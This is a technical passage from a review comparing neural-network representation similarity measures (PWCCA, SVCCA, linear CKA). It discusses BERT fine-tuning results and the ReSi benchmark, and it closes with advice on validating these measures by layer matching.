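The fine-tuning result is the best evidence that PWCCA can detect differences that matter. In that test, 100 models started from the same pretrained BERT and learned to judge whether one sentence follows from another. They did about equally well on ordinary sentences, but their accuracy ranged from 0 to nearly 60% on sentences designed to mislead a model that relies on overlapping words. PWCCA, calculated only from ordinary sentences, partly predicted these differences. It predicted them better than the other two measures did, but its advantage was consistently significant only in layers 8 to 12. In the last layer, its correlation was 0.574, compared with 0.192 for linear CKA.

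These models all inherited their faint directions from the same pretrained network, so a change in those directions is more likely to reflect fine-tuning. When the pretraining also varied, none of the three measures predicted behaviour well. Ding and colleagues point out that accuracy varied less in those tests, which would also weaken the correlations.

PWCCA's weighting seems to have made little difference in the fine-tuning test, where the appendix's layer-by-layer results for mean CCA average 0.581, slightly above PWCCA. The weighting did help in the test with deleted components, where mean CCA averages 0.753, below PWCCA. For the two tests that varied the layer, the appendix lists 0.849 and 0.857 for mean CCA, both higher than PWCCA. But their p-values are 1.0, as a one-sided test gives for a correlation in the wrong direction, so these two figures may have the wrong sign.

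Ding and colleagues ran similar tests on image classifiers but could not calculate PWCCA for them because their layers had more neurons than there were images.

### The ReSi benchmark

*ReSi* (Klabunde, Wald and colleagues, 2024) compares 24 similarity measures on six tests, using networks for graphs (data made of linked items), text and images. Two tests use models that differ only in random start, and check whether models with less similar representations also differ more in accuracy or in output probabilities. Three check whether models from the same group are more similar than models from different groups, where the groups were trained differently: on labels shuffled to varying degrees, on inputs containing a hint that gives away the label (such as a coloured dot in an image), or on altered inputs. The last test checks whether layers of one network become less similar the further apart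 they are.

The table gives ReSi's example results in the order graph, text, image. The values are rank correlations for the two behaviour tests and for layer order. For the group tests, 1 means every pair from the same group scored higher than every mixed pair. Random scores would give about 0.29 with three groups of five models, or 0.44 in the text test with altered inputs, which had two groups.

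| Test | PWCCA | SVCCA | Linear CKA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy difference | −0.05, −0.33, −0.02 | 0.01, −0.08, 0.29 | 0.27, −0.06, 0.36 |
| Output difference | 0.38, −0.32, 0.13 | 0.23, 0.47, 0.21 | 0.58, 0.48, 0.30 |
| Shuffled labels | 0.44, 0.27, 0.81 | 0.80, 0.64, 1.00 | 0.66, 0.59, 1.00 |
| Hints | 0.43, 0.32, 0.99 | 0.93, 0.36, 0.55 | 1.00, 0.38, 1.00 |
| Altered inputs | 0.57, 0.35, 0.90 | 0.67, 0.61, 0.40 | 0.75, 0.61, 0.90 |
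| Layer order | 1.00, 1.00, 0.11 | 0.44, 0.64, 0.20 | 0.89, 0.96, 0.87 |

PWCCA ordered the layers of the graph and text networks perfectly but almost completely failed on the image network, a ResNet18. Unequal widths may again be the reason, since layer width varies in the ResNet18 but not in the graph and text networks. The handling of the convolutional layers may also have contributed. CCA needs more rows than neurons, so Klabunde and colleagues treated image positions as extra rows and then kept only one row in 49, a solution they call suboptimal. Two measures that match single neurons did about as badly as PWCCA, scoring 0.01 and 0.11.

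On the other tests with the text network, a BERT model, PWCCA did no better than chance or gave results in the wrong direction. These tests used only the 872 validation sentences of the film-review dataset, and BERT has 768 neurons per layer, so at least 665 of the 768 canonical correlations must equal 1 if the layers have full rank. With a larger dataset of about 9,800 sentence pairs, PWCCA improved from 0.27 to 0.65 on shuffled labels, from 0.32 to 0.56 on hints, and from −0.32 to 0.22 on output differences. Linear CKA also improved on the first two, but by less, so the larger dataset probably made those tests easier too.

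PWCCA still ordered BERT's layers perfectly with only 872 sentences. When all layers are equally wide, chance raises every pair's score by a similar amount, so the ranking can stay correct even when the scores themselves mean little.

The group tests assume that networks in the same group resemble one another, which may not always be true. Morcos and colleagues found that networks trained on shuffled labels did not resemble one another especially closely, so a measure that fails to group them may be right. In ReSi's ResNet18 results, however, SVCCA and linear CKA both separated the groups perfectly, so the groups did differ consistently in their high-variance directions.

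PWCCA gave no usable result in several cases. Klabunde and colleagues traced the undefined values in the graph tests to negative eigenvalues in a covariance matrix. Rounding errors can produce these in directions with very little variance, and whitening then fails because it takes the eigenvalues' square roots.

### Which failures depend on the setting?

Too few inputs is a general problem for CCA-based scores, and unequal layer widths are nearly as serious. The scores did badly in both tests that compared convolutional layers of different widths, although neither test isolates width as the cause.

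Whether CCA fails to match corresponding layers depends on the setting. In the translation transformers, where layers were equally wide and inputs were plentiful, it matched them as well as linear CKA did. PWCCA gives large distances between networks trained from different random starts, which is a problem mainly when those distances are compared with distances inside one network. Among models fine-tuned from the same start, sensitivity to directions with little variance was an advantage.

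Neither SVCCA nor PWCCA reliably improves on plain CCA. PWCCA and mean squared CCA performed almost equally well in both of Kornblith and colleagues' matching tests, and SVCCA did worse than plain CCA on the transformers. In ReSi's examples, SVCCA was better than PWCCA at separating networks trained on shuffled labels but much worse at ordering the layers of the graph and text networks.

Because how well these scores do depends so much on the setting, researchers should try the layer-matching test on two or more copies of their own network before using one, with the inputs and preprocessing they plan to use. If the score can't find the corresponding layer there, they should put little trust in its results for less closely related networks.
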